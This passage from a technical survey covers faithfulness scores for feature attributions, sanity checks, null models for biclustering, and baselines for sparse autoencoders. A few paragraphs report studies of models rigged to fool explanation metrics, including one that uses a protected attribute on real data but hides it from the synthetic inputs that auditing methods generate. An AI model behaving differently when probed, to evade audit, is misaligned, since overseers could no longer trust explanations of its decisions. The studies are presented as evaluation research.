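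That claim is often unclear. "The first detector" could mean that the noise depends on the first detector, which is false, or that the first detector is enough to cause noise, which is true. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a selected set of features does not indicate which meaning is intended. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that one has to specify what it requires for each use before measuring it.

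They also consider two other explanations for the disagreement. One is that people might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. The other is that the scores might be imperfect measurements of one quantity. They reject the second because the scores would still disagree if each were calculated perfectly. They show this with a four-feature case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Switching a feature on never lowers the output in this case, so an odd response by the model cannot be the cause.

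If the scores measure different things, the setting has to determine which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues try this on credit decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They compare the refused applicant with the profile of an approved one, use Shapley values to divide the difference between the model's scores for the two among the factors, and report the factors with the largest shares.

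The first question is which approved applicant to compare with the refused one. The notice should explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving them, and help them qualify next time. A comparison with someone who only just qualified serves both purposes better. The proposed procedure allows this, but the researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

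The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Each interacting factor has a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

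Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as with the two smoke detectors. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. Their approach therefore narrows the choice and makes it visible, but a setting may not determine every part of a score.

A faithfulness score should therefore come with a description of these choices, including what "removing" a feature means. If removing the booster meant setting it to 0.5 instead of 0, its comprehensiveness would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend similar reporting for the attributions themselves. Their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, finds that every method depends on assumptions such as the reference input and the meaning of a feature's absence, and proposes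 a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Ranking the scores by reliability

Other researchers think that the disagreement arises because some scores are better measures than others, and that testing the scores can show which are better.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their tests from psychology. A personality test is unreliable if different raters score the same person differently. Tomsett and colleagues similarly tested whether a faithfulness score ranked attribution methods consistently from one image to the next. They used one image classifier, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier.

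Agreement between images was poor. On a scale where 1 means every image gives the same ranking and 0 means chance, the best result was 0.48, and people who use this statistic often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed which method came first. Removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the ranking and put the edge detector first. The experiment used a single model, so it doesn't show that such scores are always unreliable.

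Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned this kind of test into a general tool called MetaQuantus. It first makes tiny changes to the input or the model that leave the predicted class the same, and checks that the score barely changes and still ranks the explanation methods in the same order. Then it makes changes large enough to alter the predicted class, and checks that the score changes and that it gets worse. The average of these four results lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. On photographs from ImageNet, pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, got 0.70, and faithfulness correlation got 0.48.

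These numbers are hard to interpret as evidence of quality. Sparseness, which measures only how concentrated an explanation is on a few pixels, got 0.64 in the same experiment. It is more reliable than faithfulness correlation by this standard, although it does not measure faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues compare scores only within a category and state that it is impossible to establish whether a score measures the intended quality without a ground truth. Tomsett and colleagues also say that a reliable score may measure the wrong thing.

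Some researchers nevertheless choose scores on such grounds. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how removing parts of a language model affects its explanations, uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness because Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that these two measures were better than four others at favouring faithful explanations. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that comparison counted how often each measure scored a faithful explanation higher than a random one. Passing such a test is worthwhile, but it does not help anyone decide between the detector and the booster.

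Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to get around the lack of ground truth by explaining decision trees, whose series of yes-or-no tests is visible. They trained the trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. For each image, they took the pixels the tree had tested and weighted them by a standard measure of how much each test contributes to the tree. Since they regarded these explanations as perfect, they expected them to get a perfect score on every fidelity metric.

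| Score | Perfect value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

None of the scores was perfect, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that such scores are too unreliable for real use. The smoke alarm example suggests a different reading of at least some of these results. Someone can know exactly how a system works without having a list of numbers whose infidelity is 0 for every change to the input. The weights in this experiment describe how useful each test was during training, so they need not equal the change in output when a pixel changes. Region perturbation is the average fall in output, which need not be 1 for a tree. The experiment still shows that the scores do not identify this kind of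 correct explanation, which is a useful warning to anyone looking for that kind.

The two views are compatible if one first chooses what the explanation should claim and then uses reliability to choose how to measure it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for the alarm, but both calculations are exact and give the same answer every time, so no test of reliability could decide between them. Reliability is a good reason for choosing between ways of measuring the same claim, such as using average or random replacement colours.

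### Inputs that never occur

Blanking out "keys" in the earlier example leaves "The ___ to the cabinet", which is not normal English. A score based on removal counts the whole fall in the probability of "are", which may be due partly to the model's dependence on "keys" and partly to the absence of this kind of text from its training data.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much this can matter. They took a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and put a second program in front of it to detect whether words had been removed from a review. Ordinary reviews went to the original model, so its accuracy and explanations stayed the same. When the program detected that a review's important words were missing, it returned a confidence of 0 for the original answer.

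This trick raised the average comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. It also raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best real method scored 0.38 without the trick. Ordinary classifiers aren't built this way, but the experiment shows that comprehensiveness can change greatly while the model's predictions on every real review stay the same.

Rawal and colleagues tested a more realistic deception, in which a company wants to hide discrimination. The model uses a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to make decisions from real people's data, but uses an irrelevant feature for the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. The researchers then checked whether each score rated a true explanation, which names the protected attribute, above a false one.

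The prediction gap on important features failed in 3 of 10 cases, and the prediction gap on unimportant features failed in 7. In one case with German credit data, the gap on important features was 0.03 for the true explanation and 0.15 for the false one. Both scores rely on artificial inputs of the kind the model had learned to treat differently.

Smaller changes do not solve the problem. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. For a person with x₁ = 2, slightly changing either feature does not affect the answer, so the prediction gap is 0 for both, even though only x₁ matters. Only a change large enough to make x₁ negative shows that x₁ matters, but large changes are more likely to produce an input unlike any real one.

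Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar in those features alone, and checks whether the model gave them the same answer. In the example, people with a similar x₁ all get the same answer, whereas people with a similar x₂ get a mixture, so x₁ scores about 1 and x₂ about 0.5. AXE rated the true explanation higher in all ten cases of deception. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) has since adopted it.

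AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's answer, not whether the model uses that feature. A feature that the model doesn't use but that occurs alongside one it does would also score well. A bicluster index has the same limitation, because it too can only find patterns in existing cases.

Another solution is to train the model on altered inputs, so that the inputs used to test an explanation resemble its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a given family of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. This works for a developer who controls the model's training. It is less useful for a model that already exists, since retraining produces a different model. Hsia and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method, which removes the important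 features from all the training data and trains a new model from scratch.

The textured images in the decision-tree experiment are a further sign of the problem. Blacking out part of an image often leaves it looking normal if the background is black, but leaves an obvious hole if the background is textured. On the textured images, faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and infidelity increased more than ten-million-fold. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that all four scores became worse, but region perturbation rose from 0.22 to 0.23.

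### Reconstruction error and sparsity

Sparse autoencoders are trained to achieve low reconstruction error and high sparsity, and both serve as internal scores. Researchers usually report sparsity as the average number of features active at once. They often add a third score, based on the model's outputs, by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction ĥ and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

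All of these can be excellent even when the features are wrong. Suppose a model processes pictures of red or blue circles and squares, and represents each picture as the sum of one direction for its colour and one for its shape. The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Two sparse autoencoders, each with four features, learn to reconstruct the model's activations.

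| Features | Reconstruction error | Active features per picture | Sum of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, circle, square | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both reproduce the activations perfectly, so putting either reconstruction into the model would leave its outputs unchanged. The second autoencoder is sparser, whether one counts active features or adds up their strengths, and so it has the better score. But if the model decides something by colour alone, the first autoencoder has a feature for that and the second does not. The second has simply memorised the four possible pictures, which makes it the counterpart of a bicluster with a single gene: it fits perfectly because it has nothing to generalise. (With ten colours and ten shapes, memorising would take 100 features instead of 20, so a limit on the number of features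 helps.)

Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues used SAEBench, their 2025 benchmark, to test how well the internal scores predict usefulness. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of several designs and evaluated them on eight measures, including how well the autoencoders separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. Autoencoders with better internal scores did not reliably do better on the practical measures. The clearest example was a design called Matryoshka, which trains small dictionaries of features inside larger ones. It did slightly worse than other designs on the usual internal scores but much better at separating concepts.

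Even with a good set of features, it is hard to score how much each one matters for a given output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse-autoencoder features with SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and then steered the model by changing the features directly. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the effect of steering it was only 0.26 in tests with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. In the linear tests, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation for the classifier's own weights was 0.41.

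## Testing whether chance would give the same result

A good score is weak evidence if random data would often produce one just as good. To find out how often that happens, an analyst needs a null model, which describes data or networks without the structure in question. The definition of biclustering in *BicPAMS*, a paper on a software package, requires a bicluster to be both coherent and unlikely to occur by chance.

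### A one-in-10¹⁶ block that turns up anyway

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 genes and 50 conditions, and each entry is 1 if the gene is active in that condition and 0 if it is not. Under the null model, each entry has a 10% probability of being 1, independently of the others. If we choose four genes and four conditions in advance, the probability that all sixteen entries are 1 is 0.1¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁶.

But an algorithm does not choose its block in advance. There are about 41.4 billion ways to choose four genes and 230,300 ways to choose four conditions, so there are about 9.5 × 10¹⁵ possible blocks. Multiplying this by 10⁻¹⁶ gives 0.95, so a matrix of pure noise contains about one such block on average.

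| Block of ones | Probability for one given block | Number of such blocks | Expected number by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 genes, 2 conditions | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10²² | 3 million |
| 4 genes, 4 conditions | 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.95 |
| 2 genes, 8 conditions | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.03 |
| 5 genes, 5 conditions | 10⁻²⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000002 |

The first three blocks all have sixteen cells and the same probability, but one is common and another is rare because there are far more ways to choose eight genes from 1,000 than eight conditions from 50. A block of five genes and five conditions would be convincing, although it is only slightly larger than the one that chance produces.

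The Bonferroni correction multiplies a probability by the number of candidates. It is safe because the chance of finding at least one such block can't be higher than the expected number of such blocks. It can be too strict because many candidates overlap and so tend to occur together.

### What to correct for

Real biclusters often contain a few zeros. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of Bicluster Regions in a Binary Matrix and Its Applications*, therefore used a test that Koyutürk and colleagues had proposed. If a bicluster has r rows, c columns and k ones, and q is the share of ones in the whole matrix, its p-value is the probability of getting at least k ones in rc independent tries:

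p = Σ_{i=k}^{rc} C(rc, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^{rc−i}

Here C(rc, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the rc cells. For the full block of four genes and four conditions, the formula again gives 10⁻¹⁶.

Chen and colleagues then required p to be below 0.05 divided by the number of biclusters found. This corrects for the number of biclusters the algorithm found, but not for the number of blocks it could have returned. If an algorithm returned 100 biclusters from the noise matrix above, the threshold would be 0.0005, and a chance block with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ would pass.

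The difference matters for one of their real data sets, which records the presence or absence of 71 DNA bands in 698 samples of *Salmonella*. One version of their method found 14 biclusters, all significant by this test. One has only five samples and two bands, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The matrix contains 3.4 × 10¹⁵ blocks of that shape, so in random data with the same share of ones, about 30 billion of them would have a p-value at least that low. The bicluster may still be real, but the test doesn't provide evidence for it.

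One can correct for the search without counting sets of genes. In the first example, each gene has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of being active under all four of a given set of conditions. The probability that at least four of the 1,000 genes are active under all four is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by the 230,300 sets of four conditions gives 0.88, close to the earlier 0.95.

The same approach works for other coherence models, such as order-preserving biclusters. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, so about 167 of 1,000 unrelated genes will share any given order, and a bicluster with 150 genes would be unremarkable. Eight conditions can be ranked in 40,320 orders. Ten genes that share one of these would be remarkable even after correcting for every set of eight conditions and every order, with a corrected p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

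A significance test therefore depends on the coherence model, just as an internal index does. Henriques and Madeira developed BSig to deal with this dependence. They brought together scattered earlier studies and added new proposals for biclusters with different kinds of coherence, according to Castanho and colleagues.

Such tests can rule out many of the biclusters an algorithm finds. *SiBIC*, which introduces a biclustering method of that name, compares the 100 largest biclusters from each of three algorithms on human lymphoma data, using the correlations between the genes as the test statistic. All the biclusters from SiBIC had p-values below 0.05, but most of those from the other two algorithms did not.

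### Running the algorithm on randomised data

An analyst can run the same algorithm on many random matrices and see what it finds, instead of counting candidates. This accounts for the search automatically, because the algorithm searches the random matrices the same way it searches the real one. It is difficult to decide what the random matrices should have in common with the real one.

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 genes are active under 80% of the conditions and the rest under about 7%, so the overall share of ones is still 10%. Each gene is active independently of the others, so no group of genes belongs with any particular group of conditions. Those 40 genes will still form nearly two billion blocks of ten genes and ten conditions containing only ones, most of them overlapping. If every entry had the same 10% probability of being a one, the expected number of such blocks in the whole matrix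 would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. A test based on that null model would therefore accept these blocks as significant even after the strictest correction for the search.

Swap randomisation avoids this mistake. It finds two rows and two columns where one row has the entries 1 and 0 and the other has 0 and 1, then exchanges the two rows' entries. Every row and column keeps its total, so a gene active in many conditions stays active in just as many. Many such swaps remove any association between particular genes and conditions beyond what the totals explain.

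Kidane, Lawrence and Murali (2013), in *The Landscape of Host Transcriptional Response Programs Commonly Perturbed by Bacterial Pathogens*, used this method to look for responses that several bacterial infections have in common. Their matrices recorded which pathogens affected which predefined sets of genes. They made 10,000 randomised matrices, ran their biclustering algorithm on each, and used the resulting chance biclusters to calculate two p-values for each real bicluster. For a real bicluster with five pathogens and 30 gene sets, one p-value would be the share of chance biclusters with five pathogens that had at least 30 gene sets. The other would be the share of chance biclusters with 30 gene sets that had at least five pathogens. They adjusted both p-values for the number of biclusters tested and kept the larger one. 84 biclusters of increased gene activity and three of decreased activity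 passed at the 0.05 level.

Even this null model may be too crude for the data, because the gene sets overlap. Of the ten sets that appeared in the most biclusters, three contain CCL5, CXCL3 and CXCL10. A pathogen that raises the activity of these genes is more likely to affect all three sets, so the sets tend to end up in the same bicluster. Swapping entries removes this connection, so a bicluster can look significant partly because its gene sets share members. Randomising the original gene measurements and recalculating the matrix would instead keep the overlaps.

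Orme and colleagues use shuffling to decide which biclusters to delete. Their algorithm approximates the matrix by a product of smaller matrices, in which each bicluster has a column of weights, one for each row, that add up to 1. A row belongs to the bicluster if its weight is above the column's average. Some weights are above average unless all of them are equal, so the algorithm returns biclusters even from pure noise. To identify biclusters that could have come from noise, Orme and colleagues shuffle all the entries of the matrix, run the factorisation again and compare the distributions of the weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They delete a bicluster if its weights do not differ significantly from the weights from the shuffled data.

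Shuffling every entry keeps the values but not the row and column averages. Suppose each gene has its own constant expression level and there are no biclusters. Genes with high levels would have larger weights in the real matrix than any gene has after shuffling, so a false bicluster could pass the test.

Some null models draw artificial data from a simple distribution. *Biclustering reveals potential knee OA phenotypes in exploratory analyses*, a study of knee osteoarthritis, uses SigClust, which fits a single normal distribution to the real data and draws artificial data from it. SigClust tests whether two groups of patients are more clearly separated than two groups found in the artificial data.

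| Null model | What it keeps | What can wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent entries with one probability | Size and overall share of ones | Blocks of busy rows and columns |
| Shuffling all entries | Every value in the matrix | Differences between row or column averages |
| Swap randomisation | Row and column totals | Links between rows that have another cause, such as shared genes |
| One normal distribution | Overall location and spread | Skewed or irregular data without separate groups |

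A null model should keep every property of the data that could produce a good score for an uninteresting reason. But if it also keeps the structure that the analyst is looking for, real biclusters will fail the test.

### Randomising a network's weights

The obvious way to randomise a neural network is to randomise its weights, the numbers set by training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test attribution methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced weights in a trained network with random ones and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. In one version they randomised the whole network, either all at once or progressively, layer by layer. In another they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone.

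The simplest example is the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. An explanation that only traced the outlines of objects would stay the same when the weights changed, so it could not help anyone find a fault in the model, even if it looked convincing.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods produce explanations that do not depend on the network's weights. One is guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it traces influence back through the network. The review also describes a related test that trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels and checks whether its explanations differ from those for the original.

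*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that these results depend on the images. An accurate explanation and an outline of the most conspicuous object can look much alike in an ordinary photograph. So the researchers made images with two objects, a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and the result was visibly different for a random network. It did as well as the ordinary gradient on this version of the test.

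The outcome also depends on how the random weights are chosen, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found. When the researchers randomised the network layer by layer, starting with the last, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell almost to zero after the last layer was randomised and stayed there. A correlation near zero therefore does not mean that an explanation reflects what the earlier layers have learned.

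Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an explanation really stays the same whatever the weights are, it can't be faithful to what the network has learned. But a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass.

### Comparing scores with those from random networks

A stricter test is whether an explanation of the trained network scores better than explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this as a general method. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

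The proposed test is the counterpart of running a biclustering algorithm on randomised matrices. One makes B random networks, applies the whole explanation method to each of them, and counts the number N whose score is at least as good as the trained network's. The p-value is

p = (1 + N) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. To account for any search on the trained network, the researcher has to repeat it on every random network. For example, someone who reports the best of twelve layers in the trained network has to compare it with the best of twelve layers in each random one.

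Another solution is to avoid the search. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of people's brain responses to language, does not choose a layer for any main result after seeing the scores.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can pick out words like "awful" even if the network was never trained.

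For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the individual words at the start.

A third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference from the random layers was clear by the final layers. A comparison with a fully random network would not have isolated the effect of the trained layers, because it would also have removed the contribution of the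 embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Sparse autoencoders usually have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model to label them. It reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short label, such as "terms related to measurements". Then a language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The labelling score is higher when these predictions are better.

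Scoring a feature's label is similar to checking a bicluster against gene annotations, since both use evidence from outside the search. However, the usual annotation test compares a bicluster with random sets of genes, while a labelling score is compared only with the level that random guessing would reach. A feature that responds to a single word can easily score above that level.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added the missing comparison with random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of the same models. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. A third version used the weights from before training.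 As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a word occurred, so the embedding no longer identified the word.

On the largest model, the labelling scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were often similar as well, and the random versions that kept the mean and variance of the weights scored closer to the trained model than the untrained network did. A comparison with the untrained network alone would have made training look more important for these scores.

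Labels for features of random networks can be accurate. One feature of an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and its label described that correctly. Another feature, from a randomised network, responded to "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Such features can exist without training if the embeddings are already sums of a few directions. If an activation vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, then a random layer that multiplies it by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active features but with different directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

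They also found that the trained models differed from the random ones in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words that fitted one label. In the random models, features tended to respond to one word or a few. The control had the widest spread, but its features were hard to label, so a wide spread alone does not show that features can be labelled easily.

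Heap and colleagues show that a high average labelling score is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder's features came from the model's training. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they cite two earlier studies in which the comparison did separate trained networks from random ones. One study used a single-layer language model, and the other used models of board games.

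### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another test randomises the explanation method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models throughout, but prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, the direction of every feature was random and fixed. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, so training could not determine which texts activated each feature.

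These results are for one common design on a middle layer of Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. Concept detection measures how well the best single feature predicts something like sentiment or topic. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Sparse autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
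|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average labelling score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, so current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

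"Match" overstates these results. The summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best baseline for each measure, which is the one with fixed directions for concept detection and the one with nearly fixed directions for causal editing. No single baseline equals the trained autoencoder on every measure. In tests across three layers of two models, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

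The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Suppose r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The rule allows the feature to move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the feature could align with f far more closely than chance without breaking the rule. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point is almost certain to be too far from any given meaningful direction for the feature to reach it exactly, but this does not rule out partial alignment. When they raised the required similarity with r from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with f, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

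Their more general point holds despite these objections. A causal editing score of 0.72 is weaker evidence for the features when an autoencoder with a random encoder gets 0.64. The improvement over a baseline is more informative than the score, and a new design that clearly beat all three baselines would have better evidence in its favour.

### Choosing a null model for a network

A crude null model can be as misleading for a network as for a matrix. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study networks that solve the equations of physics, and looks for features that match physical concepts, which are quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. A simple test is to shuffle a concept's values across all the points and check whether the feature matches them as well as it matched the original values. Every concept in the study passed this test easily, because shuffling destroys the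 smoothness and even a network with random weights computes many smooth functions.

The researchers therefore compared each network with five untrained ones and at least fifteen trained on other equations. They put all of these through the same procedure, including a new sparse autoencoder for each, and accepted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the comparison group. Comparison with the untrained networks helps show whether training mattered, and comparison with the others helps show whether the result is specific to the equation the network was trained on.

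Researchers can test a circuit by comparing it with random sets of the same number of components. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The proposed circuit consists of six of the network's 16 attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. With the other ten switched off, the network scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of the 200 sets tested scored at least as high as the circuit.

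By the formula above, that is a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. But there are 8,008 possible sets of six heads, so if 4% of them do as well, about 320 would pass as the circuit on this measure. The p-value also doesn't account for any search. Someone who tried 25 random sets and kept the best would reach the same 96th percentile on average. The researchers acknowledge that their circuit isn't uniquely good, but they also prefer it because its heads form a clear sequence in which some collect information, others pass it on and others read it out. Random sets generally don't form such a sequence.

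## Repeating a biclustering on resampled data

A bicluster can be very unlikely to arise in random data and still depend on a handful of conditions. If it disappears or exchanges half its genes for others when five of fifty conditions are left out, there is little reason to follow up those particular genes. Analysts can check for this by rerunning the algorithm on slightly different data and measuring how much of the original result comes back.

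### One rerun, step by step

Suppose an algorithm has searched a matrix of 1,000 genes and 50 conditions, and one of the biclusters it returned has 20 genes and 10 conditions. An analyst can test the stability of that bicluster as follows:

1. Draw 90% of the genes and 90% of the conditions at random, which leaves a matrix of 900 by 45.
2. Delete the missing genes and conditions from the original bicluster. On average, 18 genes and 9 conditions remain.
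3. Run the same algorithm with the same settings on the smaller matrix.
4. Compare what remains of the original bicluster with every new bicluster, and record the best match.
5. Repeat with new random draws, and average the best matches.

The usual measure in step 4 is the Jaccard index. Suppose the closest new bicluster contains 16 of the 18 remaining genes and two other genes, under 8 of the 9 conditions. The two biclusters share 128 cells and together cover 178, so their Jaccard index is 0.72.

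Step 2 is easy to forget. Without it, even a perfect rerun would recover only 162 of the original 200 cells and score 0.81.

Drawing without replacement is also safer. A bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement, would contain some genes twice, and two copies of the same gene form a perfect additive bicluster across all conditions.

The size of the subsample also matters. With 90% of the rows and columns, the subsample still contains 81% of the original cells, so some agreement is expected. Sampling half of the rows and half of the columns is a harder test, but it can leave too little of a small bicluster to recognize. A bicluster with four conditions would keep two on average, and almost any genes look coherent under two conditions.

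Many algorithms start from random values, so they can return different biclusters from the same data. A few runs on the full matrix with different seeds show how much of the disagreement comes from the algorithm alone.

### How an agreement score can hide a missing bicluster

An analyst may also want one score for the whole result. The available measures compare a result with a reference answer, and here the original result serves as the reference. Let A₁, …, A_k be the original biclusters, cut down to the subsample, and B₁, …, B_m the new ones. Two common measures average the best matches in opposite directions:

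recovery = (1/k) Σ_i max_j J(A_i, B_j)

relevance = (1/m) Σ_j max_i J(A_i, B_j)

Here J is the Jaccard index. Recovery falls if an original bicluster does not reappear, and relevance falls if the rerun returns a bicluster unlike any of the originals.

A third measure has the confusing name "clustering error", although 1 is its best value in the version that Horta and Campello use. It pairs each original bicluster with at most one new bicluster, choosing the pairs that share the most cells in total. It then divides that total, d_max, by the size of the union:

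clustering error = d_max / |U|

A cell that lies in two biclusters of one result and one bicluster of the other counts twice in the union.

Suppose the original run returned a bicluster of nine cells and another of six, with the same three conditions but different genes. These are the scores for some possible reruns:

| The rerun returns | Relevance | Recovery | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|---|
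| Both biclusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the larger one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The larger one twice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Both, and the larger one again | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Both, and an unrelated block of 5 cells | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both, and an unrelated block of 45 cells | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One bicluster that merges the two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Relevance is perfect in the second row, although a bicluster is missing. Recovery reveals the loss, but both measures are perfect in the fourth row, where the rerun returned a duplicate. Clustering error penalises both faults. It also gives different scores for the small and large unrelated blocks, while relevance and recovery do not.

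Horta and Campello set out eight properties that a good measure should have, and worked out which measures have them.

| Property | What the measure should do | Relevance | Recovery | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of spurious biclusters | Fall when a wholly false bicluster grows | No | No | Yes |
| Coverage | Stay below 1 when a reference bicluster is missing | No | Nearly always | Yes |
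| Non-intersecting area | Fall when the result takes in background cells | No | No | Yes |
| Multiple coverage | Stay below 1 when one bicluster swallows several | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | Fall when a correct bicluster appears again | No | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | Give the same score if the two results change places | No | No | Yes |
| Homogeneity | Fall when the wrong cells in a bicluster come from a greater mixture of groups | No | No | No |
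| Maximum | Reach 1 only if the two results are identical | No | No | Yes |

Recovery lacks the coverage property only because of an odd case in which the reference contains the same bicluster twice and the result contains it once.

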